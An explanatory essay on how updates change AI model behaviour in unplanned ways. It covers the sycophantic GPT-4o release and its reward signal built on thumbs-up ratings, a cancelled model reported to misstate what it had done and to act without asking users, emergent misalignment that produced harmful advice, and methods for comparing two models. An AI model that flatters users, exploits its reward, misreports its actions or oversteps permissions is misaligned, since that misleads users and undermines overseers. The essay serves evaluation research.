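Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and most results were good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

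The company's expert testers, all experienced model designers, also talked to the model. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good results over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

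OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated and A/B tests. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

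The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal also used. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test based on those ratings shows this as an improvement. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI overruled them.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up ratings and that this was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Physicians who judge answers to other people's messages avoid this particular problem.

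Accounts conflict on how much OpenAI knew. Lambert describes the episode as a training and evaluation mistake, and reports that people who lead this kind of work at AI companies are not trying to increase user retention. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a New York Times report that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update and that managers overrode the warning because engagement mattered more. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from another team. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asks who approved the update and what scores it needed for release. It also notes that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent check of them.

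### Developer accounts from 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious unintended change, which OpenAI traced further. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, it found that the reward for this personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

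OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers given with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. The company concluded that the habit had transferred, and that reusing the model's answers as training data could spread it further. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit. A test for unchanged behaviour would have caught this only if it counted mentions of creatures, which nobody would have thought to do beforehand.

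Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to instructions rather than weights. In April 2026, Anthropic told the models in its programming tool to keep their text short. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic reversed the change four days after releasing it. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every such change, remove instructions one line at a time to see what each does, and release risky changes gradually.

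Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the model had improved in one respect. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two others. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour, but it doesn't show whether testers' unease would be enough to block one without a clear regression.

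### Narrow training, wide effects

Training on one task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

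The model seems to respond partly to the apparent purpose of the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the wider effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. A developer using physicians' feedback might therefore get different side effects from the same referral if the training text explains the medical reason for it.

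Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, before and after training, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

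The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, although the model with the largest shift also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability. Deception rose in every model, but its shifts look larger because it was already common before training. A 12-point rise from 9% to 21% gives a shift of 0.13, while the same rise from 70% to 82% gives 0.40.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no shift. This is reassuring for a developer whose physicians are careful, but the goblins and the models in Li and colleagues' experiment show that well-meant training can also have side effects. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is highly sensitive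 to apparently minor properties of the training data, and suggests that part of the effect may come from quirks of the data and the tests.

A single overall score can miss such changes. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions that many studies use to detect emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer should therefore report the result of each regression test separately instead of averaging them.

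### Looking for changes nobody predicted

Every test so far requires someone to decide what to measure. Model diffing instead compares two models and searches for whatever differs between them.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a method that needs only the models' answers:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts.
2. Ask another language model to describe how each pair of answers differs.
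3. Group similar descriptions and summarise each group as a claim, such as "the new model uses more tables".
4. Check the claims on 500 new prompts.

The method found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. It also detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, though this appeared in only 3.4% of the comparisons. But it missed a planted tendency to assume that the user was a woman, because this almost never showed in the model's answers to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues' measures can check the differences a method reports but can't count those it misses. For the urgent-care update, the developer should test with real health messages, because general prompts would rarely raise the question of sending someone to hospital.

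Other methods look inside the models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to possible next words, which can reveal the aim of the training even when the text is unrelated to it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searches the models' internal activations for features that only one of them has. Its introduction suggests that such a comparison could, hypothetically, have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o before release.

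An internal difference isn't necessarily an effect of the update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this as a challenge for model diffing and describes a way to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of using new data to examine it. A method that is good at finding small differences might also report differences that don't exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a check for this, and the method raised no false alarm when the models had no meaningful differences. A developer can run a similar check by comparing two copies of the old model.

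It is hard to say which method works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers tested one leading method on how well it detects hidden triggers in individual prompts, and another on how well an AI agent can use it to describe what a model was trained to do, so their scores can't be compared.

### A benchmark with known intent

None of these studies records what experts meant and then tests whether an update achieved it. A benchmark could do this if researchers chose the intent themselves. They would give physicians a precise rule, such as sending adults with jaw pain to hospital only if they are also sweating or breathless, and have them judge 400 answers by it. The teams competing on the benchmark would see the physicians' verdicts and written comments, but not the rule.

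The researchers would then train a set of models from those verdicts. Some would follow the rule, while others would have planted faults, such as referring everyone with jaw pain, preferring long answers, or following only one physician. The set would also need models trained on shuffled verdicts, several runs of each version, and an unchanged copy of the original model. Each team would use its own tests to decide which models followed the physicians' intent. The team's score would count the faults it missed and the good models it rejected.

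The benchmark would need minimal pairs, paraphrases, long conversations, cases that should stay the same, and repeated verdicts to measure each physician's consistency. It should also include a second part in which physicians give verdicts using their own judgement and write down their predictions before training. Clinical judgement is harder to put into words than an assigned rule, so a team could identify every faulty model in the first part and still do badly in the second.
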